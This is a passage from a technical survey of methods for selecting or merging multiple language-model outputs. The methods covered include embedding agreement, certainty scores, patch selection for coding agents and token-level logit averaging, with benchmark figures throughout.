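*ModeX* also uses shared words, but it looks for the largest group of similar candidates before choosing one. It links every pair of candidates, and the link is stronger the more words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases they share. It then splits this network in two where the links are weak, keeps the part with more candidates, and repeats until there is no clean split left. Finally, it picks the candidate with the strongest links to the rest of its group. With 16 candidates from the Qwen model, accuracy rose from 69.9%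 to 75.6% on HumanEval and from 71.0% to 78.0% on MATH-500. However, choosing the candidate whose tokens had the lowest average uncertainty did almost as well, with 73.2% on HumanEval and the same 78.0% on MATH-500.

### Comparing embeddings

Two texts can mean the same thing but share few words. Developers train an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way.

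Ontalvilla and colleagues base a selector on this, called Embedding-Based Agreement. It has four steps:

1. Sample N candidates.
2. Turn each into a vector with an embedding model. For code, they use only the extracted program, and for mathematics and summaries the whole output.
3. Put every candidate in its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups. Of all the groupings along the way, keep the one with the best silhouette score, which is high when candidates are much closer to their own group than to the next one.
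4. Average the vectors in the largest group and return the candidate closest to that average.

They tested it with up to 256 candidates. The scores for summaries are Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary:

| Task | Model | Random candidate | 16 candidates | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| HumanEval | Qwen3-8B | 83.5 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
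| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 84.5 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| News summaries | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 29.7 | 30.0 |
| News summaries | Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 28.0 | 28.2 |

Ontalvilla and colleagues summarize the gains as up to 4 points on code, up to 17 on mathematics and about 1 on summaries. The mathematics figure depends on embedding only the final answer. The method gained 16 points that way, while ordinary majority voting over the same answers gained 19. When they embedded whole solutions, the largest gain in their results was about 12 points. Solutions that reach the same answer by different routes get different vectors, which makes the groups less distinct.

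The gains also don't grow reliably with the size of the model or the sample. Llama 70B's accuracy on HumanEval rose from 79.9% to 82.1% with 64 candidates, then fell to 80.6% with 256. The method made no difference to Qwen 32B's summaries.

To test whether a candidate's position in this space predicts its quality, they skipped the grouping and picked the candidate nearest to the average of all the vectors, or the one farthest from it. On MATH-500 with 256 candidates from Llama 3.1 8B, the nearest was right 63.9% of the time and the farthest 30.0%. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85.3% and 74.7%. A candidate far from the centre is therefore clearly more likely to be wrong, but being near the centre is weaker evidence that it is right. For Qwen3-8B, the nearest candidate was barely better than a random one (84.5%), and most of the gain came from finding the largest group first.

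*Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) uses a weighted centre of the candidates instead of groups. Candidates can get more weight if they are frequent or if the model assigned them a high probability, which moves the centre towards them.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use embeddings to choose training data. Their paper, also called *Semantic Voting*, is unrelated to the study of Python tasks discussed earlier. They first group the candidates and keep only the largest group, because a few stray outputs can distort the scores. They then score each remaining candidate by its average similarity to the others, which is minimum Bayes risk decoding with cosine similarity. Finally, they train the model to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to the lowest-scoring one.

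After training towards central outputs, using 64 candidates per text, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 16.4 to 20.2 on translation from German, measured in BLEU, which counts phrases shared with a reference translation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved only from 20.2 to 20.8. Training the models to prefer outputs they were more certain of sometimes helped more, but it cut the Llama model's German score from 20.2 to 0. Training towards central outputs caused no such collapse. Because these scores measure the effect of training, they don't show how much better the central translation was than a random one.

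General-purpose embeddings are at a disadvantage here because all the candidates answer the same question and so share a subject. Oh and Lee's method, Latent Self-Consistency, adds six special tokens after each finished output, runs the model on them, and averages the internal representations they produce into one vector. Training changes only these tokens, not the model. It pulls together the vectors of outputs that reach the same answer and pushes apart the vectors of outputs that reach different answers.

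This works very well for finding the majority. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, the method chose a candidate from the largest group 94.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for Universal Self-Consistency. Its accuracy was 52.6%, about the same as majority voting's 52.5%, and it didn't need to extract the answers. An off-the-shelf embedding model reached only 43.9%.

Finding the majority helped less on code. GPT-4.1 grouped the programs that Qwen3-8B wrote for HumanEval. Latent Self-Consistency chose from the largest group for 94.5% of problems, and a weighted version of Jain and colleagues' word count did so for 86.6%. Yet the word count was right on 80.3% of problems, compared with 79.3% for Latent Self-Consistency and 77.8% for a single candidate. On HumanEval+, Llama 3.3 70B scored 76.8% with a single candidate and 75.0% with Latent Self-Consistency. When a selector finds the majority this reliably,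 most of its remaining errors occur because the majority is wrong.

### Scoring each candidate by the model's certainty

Self-Certainty does not compare candidates at all. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, give each candidate a score for how concentrated the model's token probabilities were while it wrote that candidate, and return the one with the highest score. For a candidate of $\ell$ tokens, the score is

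$$-\frac{1}{\ell\,|V|} \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} \sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V| \, p_i(v)\big)$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $i$. If every token is equally likely, each logarithm is zero and so is the score. In the earlier example with three possible tokens, probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% give about 0.31 for a single step, and 87%, 12% and 2% give about 1.04.

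The score weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including the thousands that would make no sense at that point, so it depends heavily on how low the model sets their probabilities. The token drawn at a given step does not directly affect the score, but it does affect all the later steps.

On LiveCodeBench, a randomly chosen program from Llama 3.1 8B was correct 18.1% of the time. Self-Certainty reached 21.2% with 8 candidates and 21.9% with 64, while Universal Self-Consistency reached 19.0% with 8. For the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Self-Certainty raised accuracy from 52.1% to 55.4% with 64 candidates.

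When the answers can be compared, Self-Certainty does worse than voting. On MATH with 64 candidates, it scored 56.7%, while majority voting scored 63.4%. Kang and colleagues therefore combine the two methods by ranking the candidates by certainty and giving the higher-ranked ones more votes. In one of their examples, six candidates, ranked from most to least certain, answer 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50, and get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes. The correct answer, 64, wins with 9 votes, although 50 is the most common answer and 12.5 the most certain. On MATH, this combination scored 64.1%, less than a point above majority voting.

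Kang and colleagues found that Self-Certainty improved as the number of candidates rose to 64. Ontalvilla and colleagues tested up to 256 candidates and found that accuracy fell. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, accuracy was 55.0% with 16 candidates, 54.0% with 64 and 51.7% with 256, compared with 52.8% for a random candidate. On HumanEval, it fell from 68.7% with 16 to 67.7% with 256. Ontalvilla and colleagues sampled at a slightly higher temperature than Kang and colleagues and did not exclude unlikely tokens, which may have produced more strange outputs.

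One cause could be that a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong output with an unusually high score. If 1% of outputs are like this, 16 candidates include at least one about 15% of the time, and 256 include one about 92% of the time. A score based on agreement is partly protected, because a strange output rarely resembles the others, and every extra candidate makes that clearer.

*ModeX* reports much larger losses, with accuracy on HumanEval falling from 69.9% to 55.5%. But it describes the baseline as choosing the output with the lowest negative log likelihood, which is not the quantity Self-Certainty uses, so this may not be a fair test.

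### Is the central output the best one?

The methods that compare candidates all assume that the best output lies near the centre of the candidates. This can fail when the similarity measure misses an important difference. For example, the earlier program counts the integers below n divisible by neither 2 nor 5. If we change one character so that it tests for 3 instead of 5, it returns 3 for n = 10 instead of the correct 4. Running both versions on that input shows the difference, but their embeddings may be almost the same.

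*ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) tested embedding models on such bugs. It collected 939 Python tasks, each with a correct program and up to four copies, each broken by a single edit, and ranked the programs by their similarity to the task description. The best model, Gemini Embedding 2, put a correct program first for only 33.1% of the tasks. At least one broken copy scored higher than the correct program for 66.8% of the tasks with Gemini Embedding 2 and 78.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The median difference between the scores of the correct program and its best-scoring broken copy was about 0.002 in cosine similarity. The models failed on single-character edits about as often as on edits of more than 20 characters.

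This compares programs with a description rather than with each other, so it does not test selection directly. But two programs with nearly the same vector are also nearly equally similar to every other candidate. A selector then has almost no basis for choosing between them, and both end up in the same group.

Embeddings can also place programs that do the same thing far apart. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) measured how far a program's vector moves when someone rewrites the code without changing what it does. Vectors from the models that were best at finding code by its function moved less than the others, but they still moved a lot when a rewrite split the program into functions differently or added code with no effect. A vote needs vectors that stay nearly the same under such rewrites but change with the one-character bug.

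Even a perfect measure of similarity doesn't help if the good answer is rare. Suppose eight of ten candidates test for a leap year with the first function below, and two use the second:

```python
def leap(year): return year % 4 == 0

def leap(year): return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The short version is wrong for 1900, which was not a leap year. Execution would group the eight short programs together and return one of them. *ModeX* would also return a short program, because the eight are identical. Jain and colleagues' word count would return the long version. If we count each word, number and symbol as one token, the short programs contain 11 different tokens and the long ones contain the same 11 plus 5 more. A short program shares 11 tokens with each of the nine others, or 99 in total. A long one shares 11 with each of the eight short programs and 16 with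 the other long one, or 104 in total. The word count returns the correct version only because it favours longer programs, and it would have returned the long version even if the extra condition had been a mistake.

For summaries, the most typical candidate isn't necessarily the most useful. In Universal Self-Consistency, Chen and colleagues changed one instruction to ask for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one. On government reports, a random summary scored 38.5 on Rouge-1, the most consistent one 40.2 and the most detailed one 42.4. On television transcripts, the scores were 30.2, 31.7 and 33.0, in the same order. Rouge-1 measures only shared words, so it may reward a summary for covering more ground even if some of the details are wrong. It is also a poor measure of how good a typical summary is, because words that most candidates use are likely to appear in the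 reference too.

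## How do coding agents choose among patches to a large codebase?

A coding agent lets a language model work on a software project by issuing a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, reading the result, and then issuing the next command. To fix a bug, the agent starts from a bug report (an "issue") and a copy of the project. It returns a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) surveys 242 studies of this task and divides the task into five phases, the last of which is selecting a patch.

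The agent never sees the tests that decide whether its patch is right. Contest problems come with worked examples, but an issue may have no test that triggers the bug, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Execution fingerprints are also harder to get, because the changed lines may be deep inside the project, with no single function to run on a list of inputs.

Each candidate patch also takes far more work to produce. Fujitsu's repair agent, described in *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), runs on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B and took a median of 490 model calls and 46 minutes for each run on a problem. The studies below therefore compare 4 to 16 patches per problem, not 64. But each run produces more than a patch, including any tests the agent wrote.

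### How often do patches repeat?

Some patches are short enough that several samples match word for word. Kozuchi's correct patches added a median of 3 lines, and its incorrect ones 8. Agentless, a repair system from 2024, normalizes its patches to remove differences in spacing and comments, then submits the most common one.

Eight Kozuchi runs produced 5.59 different patches per problem on average, so about 2.4 of the eight repeated another one. This can still be consistent with the study of expert routing discussed earlier, in which groups of identical patches shrank to single patches. Eight patches in 5.59 groups is only 1.43 patches per group, so at least 57% of the groups have just one member. The repeats probably cluster on problems that need a fix of a line or two, since short texts repeat far more often than long ones. An agent that adds its own comments or test files to the patch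 will repeat itself less.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, applied the exact vote from Agentless to three existing collections of patches. The numbers of problems solved were:

| Collection | Random patch | Exact vote | Exact vote among patches that pass the existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 6 agents (500 problems) | 388.0 | 384 | 392 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 7 models (300 problems) | 212.3 | 217 | 222 |
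| Defects4J, 10 samples from one model (371 Java bugs) | 47.3 | 74 | 84 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the vote did slightly worse than a random choice, probably because few of the patches matched. They came from six different agents, which are less likely to write the same text than six runs of one agent. The vote did much better on Defects4J, where all ten patches came from the same model. About half of those patches don't compile, and wrong patches that fail in different ways split their votes.

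### Finding a correct patch and recognizing it

When sampled patches rarely match, a selector needs a way other than voting to recognize a good one. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, attempt each problem in SWE-bench Verified eight times. At least one of the eight patches was correct for 79.0% of the problems, and their selector chose a correct patch for 76.4%. A single run solved 67.0%, so the selector recovered 78.3% of the gap between one run and perfect selection. That run was separate from the eight, which averaged 68.4%. Measured from that average, the selector recovered about 75% of the gap.

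The selector uses the same small model as both critic and judge. It runs the critic five times on each patch to check whether the patch fixes the issue, and drops any patch that never gets a yes. The judge then compares the remaining patches in pairs. For each pair, it must diagnose the bug, list what each patch changes, and then choose one patch or declare a tie. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a patch wins only if the judge chooses it both times. The patch with the most wins becomes the answer.

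Drawing more patches would have helped very little. With 16 runs, the share of problems with at least one correct patch rose from 79.0% to 79.2%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that extra samples need not make a correct patch easier to recognize. Suppose a problem has ten possible patches, nine correct and one wrong, and the model writes each of them 10% of the time, no matter which one is wrong. Each sample then has a 90% chance of being correct. But even in a million samples, all ten patches would appear about equally often, so we couldn't tell from the counts which one is wrong.

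A useful judge of patches 3 and 7 must choose 7 more than half of the time if 3 is wrong, and 3 more than half of the time if 7 is wrong. A judge that knows only the samples can't do both, because it sees the same evidence in both cases.

Voting on short answers works only because the correct answer is often the most common one. When nearly every sampled patch is different, agents need another way to choose, such as running tests or reading the issue and the code.

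This other source can be quite weak. Suppose that a judge, shown a correct and an incorrect patch, prefers the correct one with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \sigma$. If we ask $r$ times, independently, the majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. For a judge that is right 60% of the time, a majority of 15 answers is right about 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The critics help in the same way. If each critic call rejects a wrong patch with probability at least $\beta$ and never rejects a correct one, then with $m$ calls per patch

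$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{no correct patch}) + N^2 (1-\beta)^m e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

where N is the number of patches. Repetition can make the last term as small as we like, but it does nothing about the first.

In practice, the gains from repetition stop early. Without critics, one judgment per pair gave 75.5%, three gave 76.2% and fifteen gave 75.9%. The bound assumes that the judge is more likely to choose the better patch in every pair. If it misunderstands a patch and favours the worse one, asking again makes the wrong choice more likely, as happens in a vote when the model's most common answer is wrong.

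Better information helps more than repetition. With patches from Qwen3.6-27B, a judge that saw only the issue and the patches was right on 54% of pairs (counting a tie as half), and the selector solved 67.0% of the problems. When the judge could also look at the repository, these figures rose to 59% and 69.6%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that this raised the share of the gap recovered from 24% to 40%. Those shares imply that one run solves about 63% of the problems, but elsewhere the paper gives 66.4% for the same patches, which would make the shares 5% and 25%, still a clear improvement.

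The pairwise judge did not always beat simpler rules. These are the percentages of problems solved with eight patches from each of four models, without the critics:

| Model | Random patch | Shortest patch | Patch most similar to the others | Pairwise judge | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 75.7 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4 | 65.4 | 67.4 | 72.3 | 79.2 |
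| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8 | 29.4 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 76.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 74.8 |

Choosing a patch by similarity, the method closest to a vote, beat choosing at random for all four models, but only by 1.0 to 6.6 points. Choosing the shortest patch worked best for Gemma but very badly for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### Voting on edits instead of whole patches

A vote can also count smaller units than a whole patch. One problem in SWE-bench Verified concerns a command in Django, a web framework, that opens a database shell. Django started the shell with an empty set of environment variables, when it should have let the shell inherit the existing ones. In Python, `subprocess.run` passes on the existing variables if it receives `None`, but not if it receives an empty dictionary. The fix needs an edit in each of two places:

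```python
# in the PostgreSQL client, at the end of the function
# that prepares the settings
return args, env or None

# in the base client, in the call to subprocess.run
env=env or None
```

Six agents had submitted patches for this problem, and all six failed the official tests, so choosing one of them could not have solved the problem. Some patches made only the first of the two necessary edits, some made only the second, and others added tests or comments without completing the fix. But each edit appeared in three of the six patches. Yang and colleagues' system, PatchFusion, kept both edits, dropped the unsupported additions, and produced a patch that passed.

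PatchFusion treats two edits as equal if they replace the same lines of the original code with the same text. This is an exact match, like the vote in Agentless, but a one-line edit is much more likely to repeat than a patch with several edits and a new test file.

The system first groups patches that touch the same files and share variable and function names, then chooses one patch from the best-supported group. Next, it tries to rebuild that patch from repeated edits. It accepts the result if it is shorter than the chosen patch, changes nothing outside the same area and has more support. It can also join edits from up to three places in the code if each edit appears in at least two patches. The procedure runs no tests and calls no model.

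PatchFusion solved 426 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best single agent solved 396, and choosing among the patches at random would solve 388 on average. At least one patch was correct for 443 problems, so PatchFusion closed about 69% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing a correct patch when there was one.

The system solved 421 by choosing whole patches, and combining edits raised that only to 426. Picking the patch with the most word overlap with the others solved far fewer, 403. Combining edits helped more on the Java bugs, where it raised the number solved from 78 to 87, though an exact vote among the patches that pass the existing tests solved 84.

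Having a language model write a combined patch worked much worse than having it choose one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 396 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it chose one of the six patches, and 317 when it read them and wrote a final patch. In 96 cases, its new patch could not be applied to the code. In 92 cases, some of them among those 96, its new patch failed although a correct one was already available.

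The main caveat to the 426 is that the six patches came from different agents, mostly built on different models. A developer who runs one agent several times gets less variety. On the Java bugs, where all the patches came from one model, the share of fixable bugs that PatchFusion fixed fell from 67.7% with two samples to 57.8% with ten.

PatchFusion also has trouble distinguishing nearly identical patches. Before it combined edits, it missed 55 problems for which a correct patch was available across the two SWE-bench collections. In 42 of these, it chose the group containing the correct patch but picked a similar patch that was wrong. Comparing text overlap can make it easier to find the right part of the code than the right version of the change.

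### Running each agent's tests on every patch

Tests can separate patches that look alike. In Kozuchi, each run writes tests that should fail before the fix and pass after it, and collects tests for nearby behaviour that the fix shouldn't break. After all eight runs have finished, the selector runs every run's tests on every run's patch. A patch's score is

$$\text{score}(c_i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( 0.3\, B_{ij} + 0.7\, R_{ij} \right)$$

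where $B_{ij}$ is the share of run $j$'s bug tests that patch $i$ passes, and $R_{ij}$ is the share of its tests of existing behaviour. The second kind gets more weight because Bahrami and colleagues consider a patch that silently breaks working code the costlier mistake, and because bug tests written by an agent are less reliable.

| Choice among eight Kozuchi runs | Problems solved out of 500 |
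|---|---|
| One run, on average | 338.6 |
| Each patch scored only by its own run's tests (estimate) | 346 |
| Each patch scored by all runs' tests | 376 |
| At least one correct patch | 408 |

The benchmark's official evaluation gave 374 instead of 376. An agent's own tests are of little use for choosing among patches because the agent has usually revised its patch until those tests pass. Tests from other runs are more independent.

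The selector recovered 54% of the gap, but the tests don't account for all of that gain. In 304 of 495 cases, two or more patches practically tied for the top score, and the selector chose the shortest. A simpler baseline that ignored the other runs' tests solved 362 problems. Bahrami and colleagues describe this baseline both as ordering the patches by size and as taking the first run's patch. No single run solved more than 343, so the baseline can't simply have taken the first run's patch. If it favoured short patches, then much of the improvement over a single run came from patch length, and testing across runs added 14 more problems.

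Competing patches tie when each available test gives the same result on all of them. *TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to break such ties by revising the tests. The system first runs the project's tests on all the patches. If no test distinguishes them, a language model changes the tests and tries again, up to eight times. The model reads the project's existing test code first so that new tests fit in, and it can add tests, correct outdated ones and delete those that no longer apply. The system also lists steps that recur in failed attempts, so that the model can try something else. Once a test passes on some patches and fails on others, a separate model call uses the results to choose a patch.

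For example, one problem came from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. The first three sets of tests all checked that certain warnings were absent, and every patch gave the same result. The model then wrote a test that inspected the structure of the table of contents, and the patches gave different results.

With patches from four agents, TestGRAD solved 84.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The best single agent solved 79.2%, and the next-best selector solved 80.6%. At least one of the four patches was correct for 87.0% of the tasks, and a random choice among them would average 79.2%, so TestGRAD closed about 64% of the gap between random choice and perfect selection. When He and colleagues instead chose the patch that passed the most tests, accuracy was 80.8%. A correct patch can fail an outdated test, and a wrong one can pass many tests unrelated to the bug. Without the repeated revisions,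 accuracy fell to 75.0%, worse than choosing at random.

Adding a fifth agent lowered accuracy to 83.8%, and adding a sixth lowered it to 83.4%, although the share of problems with at least one correct patch rose to 88.0%. The new agents were weaker, so the selector had more wrong patches to reject.

### When the runs share a mistake

If most runs misread the issue in the same way, their patches agree, and so do their tests. Suppose that six of eight Kozuchi runs make the same wrong fix and the other two make the correct one. Each run's bug tests accept only its own kind of fix, and all the patches pass the tests of existing behaviour. The wrong patches score $0.3 \times \frac{6}{8} + 0.7 = 0.925$ and the correct ones score $0.3 \times \frac{2}{8} + 0.7 = 0.775$, so Kozuchi picks the wrong fix, as a plain vote would.

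Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EGSS*, call these cases consensus errors. They don't count them, but they show that an agent's own testing doesn't guarantee a correct patch. With Kimi-K2-Instruct, the agent wrote and ran its own tests on 440 of 500 problems, and its patch was still wrong on 157 of those 440.

The system collects the debugging steps from all the runs, and an agent turns them into a single set of tests. It discards patches that pass too few of these tests. Three different models then each choose one of the remaining patches, and the majority decides. Voting works here even if all the patches are different, because the models choose from a fixed list of patch labels. Using different models also makes it less likely that all the voters share the misreading that produced the wrong patches.

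With eight patches per problem, EGSS raised accuracy from 63.2% to 72.2% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and from 65.8% to 74.6% for GLM-4.6. EGSS explores several continuations at steps where the model is unsure which tool to use, rather than drawing eight independent runs. When Mao and colleagues applied the same selection method to independent runs, accuracy reached 67.6% and 70.4%, so about half of the gain came from better patches.

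Other studies give an upper bound on how many problems selectors lose to a shared wrong fix when a correct patch is available. With GPT-5.4 nano, the selector of Sunkaraneni and colleagues passed over a correct patch on 13 of 500 problems, and Kozuchi's did so on 32. Consensus errors may explain some or all of these losses. The agents produced no correct patch for 105 problems with GPT-5.4 nano and 92 with Kozuchi. Some of those problems may be unfair, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found flaws affecting about 82 of the 500. On the others, the agents need to write better patches.

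## How are predictions combined token by token?

A selector can't solve problems that every run got wrong, but PatchFusion solved a few of them by joining edits from several patches. Other methods work with much smaller pieces, using the predictions of several runs to choose each token of one new answer.

### How ThinkMerge writes one answer

ThinkMerge, the method of Wang and colleagues in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One*, merges the runs only after they have finished reasoning:

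1. Run the model K times on the question and stop each run when it writes the marker that closes its reasoning. This gives K reasoning traces and no answers.
2. Start with an empty answer.
3. For each trace, run the model on the question, that trace and the answer so far. This gives K lists of logits for the next token.
4. Average the K lists.
5. Turn the averages into probabilities with the softmax function and choose one token.
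6. Add this token to the answer, so that it now stands at the end of all K contexts.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the chosen token is the end marker.

If $z_k(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ after trace $k$ and the answer so far, the probabilities in step 5 are

$$\bar z(v) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k(v), \qquad P(v) = \frac{\exp(\bar z(v)/T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(\bar z(u)/T)}$$

where $T$ is the answer temperature, which can differ from the temperature used to sample the traces.

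In the question about the integers below 100, two traces reach 40 by different routes. If the merged answer begins "There are", the model predicts the next token twice, once from each trace followed by "There are". Both predictions give 40 the highest probability, so their average does too.

The procedure produces only one answer, so it doesn't need to test whether two programs are equal or measure how similar they are. The answer reads as continuous text because the model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, in each of the K contexts. Unlike in Universal Self-Consistency, no context contains more than one trace.

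Any filter that excludes unlikely tokens comes after the averaging. If the software filtered each list first, a token excluded from one list would get a logit of minus infinity, and its average would also be minus infinity, whatever its logits in the other traces.

Wang and colleagues also tried merging only some of the traces. One variant starts the answer as soon as K of the runs have finished, without waiting for the slowest. Another samples 64 traces and merges the K shortest, because long traces often repeat the same doubts. This can backfire in programming, where they suggest short traces may leave out necessary parts such as imports and helper functions. They also tried cutting repeated phrases from the ends of traces, but the phrases varied so much between models and tasks that no single rule worked well.

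### Averaging logits or averaging probabilities

Step 4 could average probabilities instead of logits. If $p_k(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ after trace $k$, probability averaging gives

$$P_{\text{prob}}(v) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(v)$$

Logit averaging looks almost the same, but it amounts to multiplying the probabilities. The softmax function makes $p_k(v)$ equal to $\exp(z_k(v))$ divided by a total $Z_k$, so $z_k(v) = \log p_k(v) + \log Z_k$. The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels when we normalize. At an answer temperature of 1, what remains is

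$$P_{\text{logit}}(v) = \frac{\prod_{k} p_k(v)^{1/K}}{\sum_{u}\prod_{k} p_k(u)^{1/K}}$$

One way to combine K predictions of the next token is to take the geometric mean of the K probabilities for each candidate token, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Machine-learning researchers call this a product of experts.

Suppose there are two traces and three possible next tokens:

| Token | After trace 1 | After trace 2 | Probability averaging | Logit averaging |
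|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.290 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.305 | 0.18 |

The geometric means are 0.089 for A, 0.272 for B and 0.077 for C. They sum to 0.439, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Probability averaging puts A first because one trace strongly supports it. B ranked second after each trace, but logit averaging puts it first because it is the only token that neither trace makes very unlikely.

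Whether it is good to favour B depends on what the tokens are. Suppose the model is starting the body of the function that finds the second-largest number. A begins a line that sorts the list, C begins a loop through it, and B is `if`, the start of a check that the list is long enough. Both plans can begin with that check, so B is a good choice. But if the tokens are final answers to the counting question, with A standing for 40, B for 31 and C for 50, logit averaging gives the answer 31 a probability of 62%, even though it is wrong and neither trace favoured it.

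*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares probability averaging to a logical OR and logit averaging to a logical AND. It also proves that under both rules, the merged probability of any token, including the correct one, is at least the geometric mean of its separate probabilities. This holds for probability averaging because an ordinary average is never below the geometric mean. Logit averaging divides each token's geometric mean by the sum of all the tokens' geometric means, which is never more than 1, so the division can't lower it. In the example, B is guaranteed at least 0.272, and it gets 0.290 from probability averaging and 0.62 from logit averaging.

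The guarantee is fairly weak because it compares the merged prediction with a typical trace, not with the best one. If A is correct, trace 1 alone gives it a probability of 0.80, and both rules give it much less.

Experiments on single tokens don't show a clear winner either. *Information from coincidences* (2026) tested GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by merging its predictions for several wordings of the same prompt. Logit averaging did better on two of five tasks, probability averaging on two others, and the fifth was too close to call. When the model had to name capital cities, one wording worked much better than the rest, and logit averaging with equal weights did worse than that wording alone. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) merges a model's predictions under two prompts to keep its answers faithful to retrieved documents. Logit averaging did slightly better there.

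The difference between averaging probabilities and averaging logits may grow over a long answer. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes probability averaging as drawing a token from one model picked at random. The other models may assign that token a very low probability, and they then have to continue from text they would rarely have generated. The same can happen when combining predictions across traces. This may explain why averaging probabilities did worse than averaging logits in every setting Wang and colleagues tested on AIME 2025.

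There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from averaging probabilities. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if we average the members' probabilities for whole answers and then sample one, the chance that it is correct is the average of the members' chances. With K traces from the same model, that equals Pass@1 on average, so the extra traces don't improve accuracy. Sampling token by token with equal weights is a slightly different procedure, but close enough for the result to be relevant. Always taking the most probable answer, as majority voting does, avoids the problem.

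### When the traces have already decided

The probabilities in the table are unusually even. A model is often almost certain of its answer by the time it finishes reasoning about a closed question, as Bahuguna found on GPQA.

Suppose that after each of three traces the model must write 40 or 31. After two of them it favours 31 at odds of 1,000 to 1, and after the third it favours 40 at 700 million to 1. Averaging the three probabilities gives 31 about 67%. Averaging acts as a majority vote here because the model is nearly certain after each trace, so each trace adds about one third to the probability of its favoured answer and almost nothing to the other.

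Logit averaging multiplies the three traces' odds and takes the cube root. The two traces for 31 contribute 1,000 × 1,000, or a million to one, and the trace for 40 contributes 700 million to one, so the product is 700 to 1 for 40. The cube root is about 9 to 1, or 90%, so one very confident trace has outweighed two less confident ones. This would help if confidence were a good sign of correctness, but among answers to the same question in Bahuguna's data it wasn't.

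### From the answer marginal to a token rule

ThinkMerge is a procedure that Wang and colleagues justify mainly by experiment. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, start from a goal and derive a very similar procedure. Their goal concerns the answer marginal, which we can split into the chance of each trace and the chance of the answer $a$ after it:

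$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

Drawing an answer from this distribution is the same as running the model once. To favour the answers with the most support, they raise every marginal to a power K and rescale:

$$P_K(a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)^K}{\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid q)^K}$$

In the earlier example, two routes lead to the correct answer, 40, with probability 30% each, and one leads to 31 with probability 40%. The marginal probabilities are therefore 0.6 for 40 and 0.4 for 31. With K = 4, raising these to the fourth power gives 0.1296 and 0.0256, and normalizing them increases the probability of 40 to about 84%.

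An older method, power sampling, applies the power to complete outputs, including the reasoning. With K = 4, the route to 31 gets 0.0256 and each of the two routes to 40 gets only 0.0081. The wrong answer, 31, then has a probability of 61%, because power sampling raises each route's probability to the power separately instead of first adding the probabilities of the two routes to 40.

The marginal is a sum over far too many traces to compute. But if K is a whole number, we can multiply out the power. It is a product of K copies of the same sum, and each term of the result takes one trace from each copy:

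$$P(a \mid q)^K = \sum_{r_1,\ldots,r_K}\, \prod_{i=1}^{K} P(r_i \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r_i) = \mathbb{E}_{r_1,\ldots,r_K}\!\left[\,\prod_{i=1}^{K} P(a \mid q, r_i)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over K independently sampled traces, so we can estimate it by sampling. It is also the probability that K separate runs all give the answer $a$, so $P_K$ describes the answer we would get if we kept only sets of K runs that agreed completely.

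With long answers, almost no set of runs would agree completely, which is also the problem with voting on programs. The formula doesn't require the runs to match, because the model can compute the probability of a given program after each trace without generating it. To estimate the average, Arzhantsev and colleagues sample S groups of K traces each. Ideally, they would multiply the probabilities of every possible answer within each group, then add the products across groups.

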